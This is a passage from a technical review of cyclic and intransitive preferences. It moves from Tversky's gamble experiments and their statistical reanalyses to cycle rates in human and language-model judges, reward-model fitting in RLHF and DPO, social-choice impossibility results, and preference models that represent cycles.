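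Eighteen students took a short pretest, and Tversky continued with the eight whose answers showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they made 20 choices from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles in between. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. One participant picked a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but a over e only 3 times. Tversky reported that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, which means that no ranking of the gambles agreed with all of a participant's majority choices.

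In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution. With a valid test, they found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. Ranyard and colleagues, using more accurate methods developed since then, found significant violations for three.

### Changing preferences or real cycles

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a significant violation wouldn't show that anybody had cyclic preferences. They imagine a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places at a time and always picks the one closer to her classroom. She teaches in a different building each day, so the places, from nearest to farthest, are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, but on any given day her choices follow a ranking.

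This explanation is testable, because changing rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. Any ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$, so

$$P(x \text{ over } z)\;\ge\; P(x \text{ over } y)+P(y \text{ over } z)-1.$$

If the professor picked A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, a mixture of rankings could explain her choices only if she picked A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If she did so only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture could explain her choices, even though her majority choice in every pair would fit the ranking A, B, C. In general, the probability of picking A over C must be at least the probability of picking A over B plus the probability of picking B over C, minus 1. For up to five items, a mixture of rankings can explain the choice probabilities if and only if this inequality holds for every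 choice of A, B and C among them.

Tversky's participant above picked a over c 14 times out of 20 and c over e 12 times. If the choices came from a mixture of rankings, those rates would imply picking a over e at least 30 per cent of the time, but the participant did so only 15 per cent of the time. With 20 answers per pair, that 15-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points, so this triple alone is weak evidence against a mixture. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the pairs together, a mixture of rankings fit the choices of at least six of the eight participants acceptably.

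They also examined 107 data sets that combine the answers of many participants, often from experiments designed to cause cycles. In 12 of them the choices fell outside what a mixture allows, and in four the violation was statistically significant. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about that many significant results by chance. Because these data sets combine different people, they are weaker evidence about whether any individual has cyclic preferences.

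A mixture of rankings can also fit the choices of someone who never had a ranking. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time. This person makes each of the three choices two-thirds of the time, just as the professor does. Regenwetter and colleagues object that explanations based on error often need implausibly high error rates, and a third is high. But the example shows that their test can miss a real cycle.

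Bayesian reanalyses give less support to a mixture of rankings. They test whether the mixture predicts the data better than a model that allows any choice probabilities. According to Ranyard and colleagues, these tests gave strong evidence against the mixture for three of Tversky's eight participants, including the one above, and for about a quarter of the participants in later replications.

Ranyard and colleagues also suggest that real cycles could arise because people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances instead of valuing each gamble separately. In their model, the log-odds of taking the larger prize change by a fixed amount with each step between the two gambles in the table. For the participant above, the fitted log-odds are close to 2.5 minus the number of steps, so this person usually takes the larger prize when the gambles are one or two steps apart and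 the better chance when they are three or four apart. The model's two fitted numbers describe all ten choice probabilities reasonably well, and they imply a cycle.

Ranyard and colleagues compared this model with a threshold model on Tversky's data and four replications. For two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions, the best-fitting version of the two models fitted well and implied cyclic majorities. This is the best evidence that some people's cycles are more than noise. The two-thirds figure doesn't estimate how common cycles are in everyday judgments, because Tversky designed the gambles to cause cycles and studied only people who had already shown the pattern.

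Asking each question twice within a session would help separate the explanations. The professor would give the same answer both times on the same day, but a person who slips at random would often contradict themselves.

Someone fitting a cost function can remove the professor's cycle by adding her classroom to the description of each option, as adding the time of day did for the park and the lit street. No added detail helps when someone chooses between two gambles by weighing their differences.

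### Human labels in AI training data

For chatbot answers, researchers more often report how much annotators agree with one another. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an agreement rate of 65.7 per cent for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Its human-labelled part has about 650 questions with two answers each, and four people judged every pair.

Agreement and cycles are related only under strong assumptions. Suppose every annotator independently picks the better answer with the same probability $q$, whichever pair they see. Two annotators then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, and one annotator's judgments of three answers form a cycle with probability

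$$q^2(1-q)+(1-q)^2q = q(1-q).$$

The cycle rate would be half the disagreement rate, so if two annotators have a 65.7 per cent chance of agreeing on a pair, 17 per cent of triples would be cyclic. But if annotators disagree because their tastes differ, each annotator's own judgments could contain no cycles.

No published count of cycles in the human labels of a large AI preference data set seems to exist. The usual format rules out such a count, because each annotator sees only two answers to a question and a cycle needs at least three. A few collections come closer to allowing a count. The benchmark MT-Bench has answers from six chatbots to each of its 80 questions, along with human judgments of pairs of answers.

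Preference labels derived from votes can't form a cycle, however inconsistent the voters were, if the preferred answer always has the higher score. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. At least 95 per cent of them are labels of this kind, taken from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts that treats one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score.

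Cleaning a data set can have a similar effect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and selected 26 million to train reward models. Human annotators checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run the code in programming answers, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked.

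Liu and colleagues used no further human labels for the tens of millions of remaining pairs. They kept a pair without relabelling it if their best reward model was confident enough that the existing label was right. The reward model gives every answer a single score, so labels that all agree with it can't form a cycle. Finding no cycles among these pairs would therefore be no evidence that the people who first labelled them were consistent.

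The largest Skywork models trained on the selected data, with 8 billion parameters, were among the best open reward models of 2025 on seven benchmarks. This shows that careful selection helps a reward model predict preferences, but it doesn't measure how often individual annotators contradict themselves.

### When language models are the judges

Language models now supply many of the comparisons used in training and testing. Their consistency is easier to measure than people's, because a researcher can ask them about every pair as often as necessary. But their cycle rates apply only to the models, so they can't replace the missing human figures.

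Jahan and colleagues had three models compare long answers to the same question. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The baseline of a quarter may not apply to these figures. Jahan and colleagues compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, and they call a triple "not testable" if B wins both of its comparisons, because the comparison of C with A can't then create a cycle. If they left these triples out of the total, random answers would form cycles in a third of the remaining triples. If they also left out triples in which B loses both, the baseline would be a half.

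Gemini produced cycles three times as often as GPT-4o, but all three models agreed with the human preference at nearly the same rate, in 68 or 69 per cent of pairs.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also counts cases in which a model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. In the UltraFeedback data set, these occurred in 10.8 per cent of samples for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 7.6 per cent for the one with 70 billion.

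Noise around a single ranking does not explain all of this inconsistency. Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two people should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. If the cases were evenly spaced on a Bradley–Terry scale, the share should have fallen quickly, because most triples in a larger set contain cases that are far apart and easy to order.

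Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four data sets. Qwen had the lowest on three of them, but its rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the procedure.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested the noise explanation. They asked seven language models to compare every pair among 50 items, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation. The tasks included judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and saying which of two cities had more people. For nearly every model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. The violations remained significant when they held the wording and order fixed.

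Such violations occurred even on the factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as one of the three largest of the 50 cities and sometimes as one of the smallest. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, much as the changing rankings explained the professor's choices.

When one model's judgments are used to train another, the second model may reproduce the cycles in them. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by filtering the data. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 chatbots, showing it each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the two results conflicted. Within each group of answers linked by cycles, they ranked the answers by number of wins and removed the judgments that contradicted this order. They then trained a smaller judge on the remaining data, about 80 per cent of the original.

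They tested the trained judge on answers from seven other chatbots. On average, the filtering reduced what they call non-transitivity from 64.28 to 50.50 per cent. These figures are much higher than the other cycle rates because they measure the share of answers that belong to a group linked by cycles, not the share of triples that are cyclic. In the example with five routes, where only E over A broke alphabetical order, 30 per cent of the triples were cyclic, but this measure would be 100 per cent because cycles link all five routes.

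The treatment of ties raises the figures further. If a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, Yu and colleagues count all three answers as non-transitive. Those judgments make sense if a tie only means the difference was too small to notice. A tie here can also mean that the judge changed its preference when the answers were shown in reverse order, so some of the measured non-transitivity comes from a bias towards whichever answer appears first or second.

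The improvement depended on which data Yu and colleagues removed. When they discarded a random 20 per cent instead, the judge was about as inconsistent as one trained on everything. In a test with questions from the same source as the training data, average inconsistency was 60 per cent with all the data, 60 per cent after random removal and 47 per cent after filtering.

Agreement with people rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. Removing cycles can't correct a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer answer, because a judge with that bias would never form a cycle. GPT-4o had the fewest cycles in the comparison by Jahan and colleagues, but it chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people.

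## Reward models fitted to many people's comparisons

Developers usually fit a single reward model to comparisons from many people. This adds a difficulty because annotators can disagree with one another even when each one is careful and consistent.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces it to Christiano and colleagues (2017), who asked people to compare short clips of Atari games and simulated robots, then used their choices to train programs. OpenAI's InstructGPT later showed that the method works well for language models.

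Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, which produces the *reference model*. For each prompt $x$, this model generates two answers, and an annotator picks the better one.

The reward model is usually a language model too. It turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a feature vector $\varphi(x, y)$, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. A small final layer computes a score $r(x, y)$ from these features, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over all the comparisons, and usually adjusts the features at the same time. Nobody chose these features, so they don't come with known meanings, unlike the delivery robot's five features, which its designer can explain.

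In the last stage the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If $\pi$ stands for the chatbot's probabilities of giving each answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference model, training maximises

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best solution is

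$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, training changes the probabilities to about 35, 27 and 37 per cent. With $\beta = 0.25$, the third answer gets 96 per cent. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 100 per cent, so a reward model that puts the best two answers in the wrong order can make the chatbot give the second-best answer nearly every time.

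In 2026 this procedure is still the standard starting point for newer methods. One popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The chatbot's probabilities can therefore serve as the score, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on them directly. DPO still gives each answer a single score, so a cycle is as much of a problem for it as for a reward model.

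Developers have also changed the criteria for the comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes how Anthropic first asked annotators to judge answers by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and later wrote a longer set of principles to guide the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so the same mathematics applies to pooling conflicting principles as to pooling conflicting human judgments.

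### Consistent people and cyclic majorities

Suppose three people rank three answers to the same question. Each of them has a clear priority and sticks to it:

| Person | Priority | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | accuracy | A | B | C |
| Ben | brevity | B | C | A |
| Chloe | tone | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer answer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, although a reward function can fit each person's ranking perfectly. The professor in the earlier example used these same three rankings on different days. If each person compares each pair once, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, which matches nobody's ranking.

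Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how likely such cycles are. They assume that at least three annotators each have a strict ranking of $n$ answers, drawn at random from what they call a Luce model. Its simplest case makes every ranking equally likely. They prove that, even if the number of annotators stays fixed, the majorities contain a cycle with probability at least $1 - e^{-\text{poly}(n)}$, where $\text{poly}(n)$ is a polynomial that grows with $n$.

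The simplest case shows why. Three people can rank three answers in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. If 30 answers are split into ten groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{10}$, or 56 per cent. With 300 answers it is 0.3 per cent. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether is even lower, because a cycle can also involve answers from different groups.

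A cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if one answer still beats all the others, but Liu and colleagues prove that such a winner also becomes rare as the number of answers, $n$, grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that rankings are random. If every ranking is equally likely, people have no tastes in common and the population splits evenly on any pair of answers. Equal scores then describe the population exactly, and the cycles come from chance majorities in a small panel. Real annotators agree about many things, such as factual errors and rudeness, and they rarely compare hundreds of answers to one prompt. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, the cyclic part was only about 4 per cent of the total. The theorem shows that consistent individuals don't guarantee a consistent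 group, but it doesn't predict how many cycles a developer should expect.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers offered a reason why training often works anyway. According to Dong and colleagues, the paper shows that in the common case where only one person labels each pair, RLHF respects the majority preferences and ranks first any answer that beats all the others.

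The earlier example with majorities of 60, 88 and 60 per cent shows why. The fit ranked B above A because B beat C so often, even though most people preferred A to B. With one label per pair, a large majority counts no more than a small one. If each label matches the majority for its pair, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, which gives the right order.

However, a randomly chosen person would report the majority's preference for A over B only 60 per cent of the time. Using one label per pair stops large majorities from outweighing small ones, but it makes each label a less reliable guide to what most people prefer. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the result of Xiao and colleagues places no restriction on the score each answer can have. A real reward model has to compute its scores from features.

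### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues study this restriction in a setting they call *linear social choice*. Each person ranks the answers by a weighted sum of the answers' features, and the pooled reward must also be a weighted sum of those features. Ge and colleagues want the pooled reward to have two properties. *Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted reward produces that ranking.

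They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can fail both, even if everyone compares every pair. In the following example, nine people use the weights (1, 3) and a tenth uses (−1, 0):

| Answer | Features | Score from each of the nine | Score from the tenth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (40, 20) | 100 | −40 | 2.84 |
| b | (20, 20) | 80 | −20 | 1.85 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−2, 1) | 1 | 2 | −0.06 |

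All ten people prefer d to c. The fitted weights are about 0.049 and 0.043, which put d below c.

The model would rank d above c only if the weight on the second feature were more than twice the weight on the first. The score gap between b and c would then be more than three times the gap between a and b. But people split nine to one on both pairs, so the loss is lower when the two gaps are closer in size. Misordering c and d adds little to the loss, because their features are so similar that any moderate weights give them nearly the same score. The five disputed pairs therefore determine the weights, and the unanimous pair has almost no influence.

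This couldn't happen if each answer had its own free score. Since everyone prefers d to c, anyone who prefers c to some third answer also prefers d to it. So d wins at least as often as c against every other answer, and it also wins every comparison with c. It therefore has more wins in total and a higher Bradley–Terry score. In the linear case, c and d share two weights with a and b, and changing the weights to correct the order of c and d worsens the fit to the other pairs.

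The proof by Ge and colleagues uses the same idea. Two groups of people rank three answers in opposite orders, and the fit to their comparisons fixes the weights. Each answer also has a near-copy, placed so that everyone prefers the copy of the worst answer to the original while the fitted weights favour the original. As the copies move closer to the originals, they have less and less effect on the weights. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof gives an incorrect weight vector, but that one can correct it.)

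The theorem applies to any convex loss that never falls as the rejected answer's lead grows, provided the loss can go below its value at a tie. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss and the ranking support vector machine's penalty. Switching from one such loss to another therefore can't guarantee that the reward will respect unanimous preferences.

If the loss penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair instead of with each person, the fit satisfies majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority preferences can always respect unanimity. They construct majority preferences that form a ranking no linear reward can produce, so any linear reward must reverse some of them. Whichever ranking the rule returns, some group with the same majority preferences unanimously disagrees with it on at least one pair.

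They do find a rule that has both properties. Among the answers that some linear reward can rank first without reversing a unanimous preference, the rule picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list, testing each possibility with a linear program. The rule requires the majority preference for every pair, and whether that preference is unanimous. It also assumes that a linear reward can fit each person's ranking. Without that assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, and the rule then returns nothing.

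### More flexible rewards and better comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the reversal to a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair, a large predicted gap in either direction adds to the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Pairs whose feature differences are large or point in common directions have the most influence on how the fit distributes this limited weight.

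They show that limiting the weights can by itself reverse a preference, even when all the comparisons come from one perfectly consistent person. Suppose someone with weights (0.5, 1) compares answers at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The answers score 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so this person prefers the third to the second. If training fixes the length of the weights at 1, the Bradley–Terry fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that widens the large gaps between the first answer and the other two. The third answer's reward is then about −0.09, below the second's reward of 0. The person's own weights, shortened to length 1, would have ordered all three answers correctly. Penalties on large weights have a similar limiting effect, so a reversed preference doesn't prove that the features were inadequate.

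Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, can also reverse a unanimous preference. In their example, two people care only about the first of two features, a third cares only about the second, and each wants more of the feature they care about. In nearly every pair, the answer with more of the first feature has much less of the second. A reward that *subtracts* both features ranks those pairs as the first two people do, because the drop in the second feature is always larger than the rise in the first. But one answer is slightly better than another on both features, so all three people prefer it, and the reward still ranks it lower.

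A polynomial could in principle correct this one pair. Hollender and Kraiczy prevent that by placing the other answers so that this linear reward is the only polynomial of the allowed degree, up to an added constant, that gives them exactly the scores an unrestricted fit would choose. For degree $k$, $k(k+1)+2$ answers are enough, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

A polynomial of high enough degree can produce any scores for a given set of answers, which removes the problem for that set, but the theorem shows that no fixed degree is enough for every set. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights, and they conjecture that it extends to the large networks that developers use. None of these results shows how often reward models reverse unanimous preferences in practice.

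Their positive result is that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that nobody compared, if the difference vectors have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Under these conditions, the loss from one person's comparisons depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to that person's own weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every person's weights. That would lower the total loss, so the original weights can't have minimized it.

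Dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss makes the lengths equal. Kingston and Egerstedt did this when looking for the best direction of the weights. In the example with ten people, this alone corrects the mistake. The fitted weight on the second feature becomes about eight times the weight on the first, and d rises above c.

Covering the directions evenly is much harder. With hundreds of features, a chatbot's answers are unlikely to differ in all directions equally often, and annotators can compare only existing answers. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collecting more of them. They also give an example with two groups of people where the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and the fit still reverses a unanimous preference, so both conditions matter.

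Majority consistency can fail even under ideal coverage, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51 per cent of people share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the larger group completely. A shift of two percentage points would then switch the reward to the other group's weights. A compromise between the two sets may be better.

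### A correction for each answer

With the correction that Nasipuri and colleagues add for each item, which they call slack, the reward of answer $a$ is

$$r(a) = \theta \cdot \varphi(a) + \varepsilon_a.$$

They require the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by at least a margin $\eta$ for every unanimous preference, and for every majority preference that remains after they remove cycles. A linear program finds the weights $\theta$ that need the smallest total correction. The corrected reward always satisfies both properties that Ge and colleagues ask for, without any assumption about the people or the features.

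But a new answer has no correction, so a chatbot's developer can score it with only the linear part, and the fit with the smallest total correction doesn't always have the best linear part. For example, four answers might have the values −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and one person might rank them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The total correction is smallest with a slightly negative weight, which orders four of the six pairs wrongly. A positive weight orders only two pairs wrongly but requires larger corrections. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair in which the linear part alone falls short of the margin.

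They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for debate. They sampled 500 of the 2,710 groups at a time and described each statement by 768 features from a language model. The linear part of their reward violated 1.39 per cent of the preferences, and a linear Bradley–Terry fit violated 17.51 per cent. They also repeated the test with fewer features:

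| Features | All violations, slack method | All violations, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs violated, slack method | Unanimous pairs violated, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Nasipuri and colleagues calculated these violation percentages from the same preferences they used to fit the weights, and they report no test on other groups. A ranking of four statements depends on three score gaps, so 768 weights, one per feature, can reproduce any rankings for 256 groups, provided the features have no special linear relations. By an extension of Cover's counting method to separate sets of four, random rankings for about 400 groups have a 50% chance of a perfect fit. A low violation rate for 500 groups is therefore only weak evidence that the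 weights capture something people care about.

The table fits this explanation. With 150 features, the slack method's advantage shrinks to about two percentage points, and the Bradley–Terry fit violates fewer of the unanimous preferences. The methods also differ in that the slack method is designed to reproduce the direction of each majority, which the test counts, while the Bradley–Terry fit is designed to predict the share of people on each side. Nasipuri and colleagues also limited the Bradley–Terry fit to 100 iterations, so it may not have reached its best weights. Fitting both methods to 500 groups and testing them on the remaining 2,210 would show which one ranks new statements better.

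The total correction is also easier to interpret when compared with the correction needed by a reward that ignores the features. That baseline is four times the required margin for each group, or 0.02 in all with the margin of 0.00001 used here. With 768 features, the version without the extra penalty needed a correction of only 0.002, so the linear part removed about nine tenths of the baseline. With 150 features, it removed less than two fifths. This comparison is a more useful measure of how well the features account for the preferences, although a large number of features can lower the correction by chance.

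### Poor features and real disagreement

The two-part division of the loss by Dong and colleagues helps to tell whether a reward model needs better features or faces disagreement that no single score can reproduce. To calculate the two parts, let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $q$ the probability that the reward model predicts. Let $p_\varphi$ be the average of $p$ over all the pairs that look the same to the reward model, because their features are identical. The loss above the lowest possible level is then exactly

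$$\text{average of } D(p \,\|\, p_\varphi) \;+\; \text{average of } D(p_\varphi \,\|\, q).$$

The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the information lost by using the features. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how far the reward's predictions are from the information that remains.

In their example of a cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the three answers have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward model's input is only the first feature, it must give the first and third answers the same reward, and all the loss, about 0.08 bits per comparison of two different answers, is embedding loss. If its input includes both features, the same 0.08 bits are agreement cost instead.

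Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the agreement cost, provided the reward's predictions are no more extreme than the probabilities it is fitted to. The limit grows with the square of the summed log-odds around each group of three answers, so a few strong cycles can raise it more than many weak ones. In the example, the limit is a little under a third of the actual agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They used a general-purpose language model to turn the text of each item into features, and varied how many of these features the reward could use. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in all three data sets. They report that the sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate number of features for the jokes and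 sushi, and that it can be for the chatbot answers too.

Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, but the split between the two terms shows whether better features would help. They can reduce the loss if most of it is embedding loss. If most of it is agreement cost that remains after careful fitting, better features of the answers won't help, and a developer has to decide whose preferences the score should follow.

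Repeated training doesn't automatically find a good balance. Dong and colleagues consider a loop in which each new reward makes high-scoring answers more common, and the next reward is fitted to comparisons of those answers. The loop can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same score, because otherwise the better-scoring ones keep becoming more common. This loop omits ordinary RLHF's penalty for moving away from a reference model. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss increased.

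## Preference models without a single ranking

The majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe form a cycle, since two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50 per cent for each of these preferences, but the actual share is 67 per cent. To match the judgments more closely, a developer can score pairs of answers instead of single ones, train the chatbot to give a mixture of answers, or try to recover the separate rankings.

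### Scoring pairs

The most direct way to fit a cycle is to train a language model that reads both answers together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent any pattern, but comparing 100 answers with one another takes 4,950 runs, and the prediction may change when the two answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their *General Preference Model*. It runs once per answer and turns the answer into a vector. If the vectors of A and B are $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$, the log-odds of A over B are

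$$s(A \text{ over } B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of the expression, so the order of presentation doesn't affect which answer wins. The expression equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so an answer beats any answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

The model fits the cycle with A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, each with length 0.89. The angles from A to B, B to C and C back to A are all 120°, which has a sine of 0.87. All three log-odds are therefore $0.89^2 \times 0.87 \approx 0.69$, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3.

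One number per answer would not be enough, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their product. The two-number formula also includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes $a_1 - b_1$, a difference between scores.

If the vectors can have any magnitude, two coordinates per answer are enough to reproduce any pairwise log-odds among three answers. Larger sets may need more coordinates, in which case the model applies the formula to each successive pair of coordinates and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with $n$ coordinates can reproduce every possible table of log-odds among $n$ answers when $n$ is even.

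In practice, every vector has length 1 and the prompt sets the scale. With only two numbers per answer, the log-odds for one pair among three answers then can't exceed the combined log-odds for the other two pairs. The model therefore can't fit the earlier example with majorities of 60, 88 and 60 per cent, because the log-odds are 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4. Adding two more numbers per answer removes the limit, because the first two can then form a shorter vector while the added two bring the total length to 1.

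To test the General Preference Model, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, where a language model had rated answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They used a different criterion to decide each pair in a cycle. The General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly, while a single score predicted 50 to 63 per cent of them. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three judgments in a cycle, so no single score could have exceeded 67 per cent. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it gives no evidence that human preferences contain them.

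On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best version of the General Preference Model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with a larger one. But RewardBench compares only two answers to each prompt, so it contains no cycles, and the gain doesn't show that cycles matter.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a chatbot, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but also to answers up to 65 per cent longer. After a correction for length, the single-score model did better in 10 of the 12.

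### A ranking plus a cycle

Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C. The two-number model can't represent this because the vectors of A, B and C add up to zero. D's log-odds over them therefore also add up to zero, whatever D's vector is, so they can't all be positive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that four numbers per answer are enough for such a case, because the first two can represent the cycle and the other two can put D above it.

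They also argue that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles make it impossible to represent a better answer. But their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's answers in advance. With four or more numbers per answer, the model could represent D as the better answer if the vectors in the cycle they use were moved into a single plane.

Their own model adds an ordinary score $r$ to the cyclic term:

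$$s(A \text{ over } B) = r(A) - r(B) + \text{cyclic term}.$$

In the example, the cyclic term can be kept to at most 0.8. Then if A, B and C have equal scores and D's score is 1 higher, D beats all three by at least 0.2, whatever D's vector is. Splitting preferences into a score and a cyclic term resembles the Hodge decomposition, but the model learns both parts from the text of the answers.

The two parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. In a trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The cyclic term therefore contained some of the ranking, so $r$ alone doesn't give the model's ranking.

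They trained all the models on the same 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Numbers per answer | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model | 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
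| Ranking plus cycle | 3 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Ranking plus cycle | 5 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The combined model beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and by 0.85 with Llama. Huang and colleagues emphasise questions with several equally good answers, but on those the gain with Llama was from 73.53 to 74.51 per cent, or one question out of 102. Small design changes had effects of a similar size. Letting the vectors vary in length, for example, raised the five-number Llama version from 70.67 to 71.25, above every model in the table. The General Preference Model's large lead on the first RewardBench had also nearly disappeared.

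Huang and colleagues trained chatbots by giving the ranking more weight at first and increasing the weight of the cyclic term over three rounds. With Gemma as the preference model, the chatbot won 46.8 per cent of its comparisons on a set of hard prompts. A chatbot trained by a standard method with a single score won 40.9 per cent, and one trained with the General Preference Model won 42.1 per cent. These figures combine the effects of a new preference model and a new training method, and the judge was again a GPT model.

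### A mixture that no alternative beats

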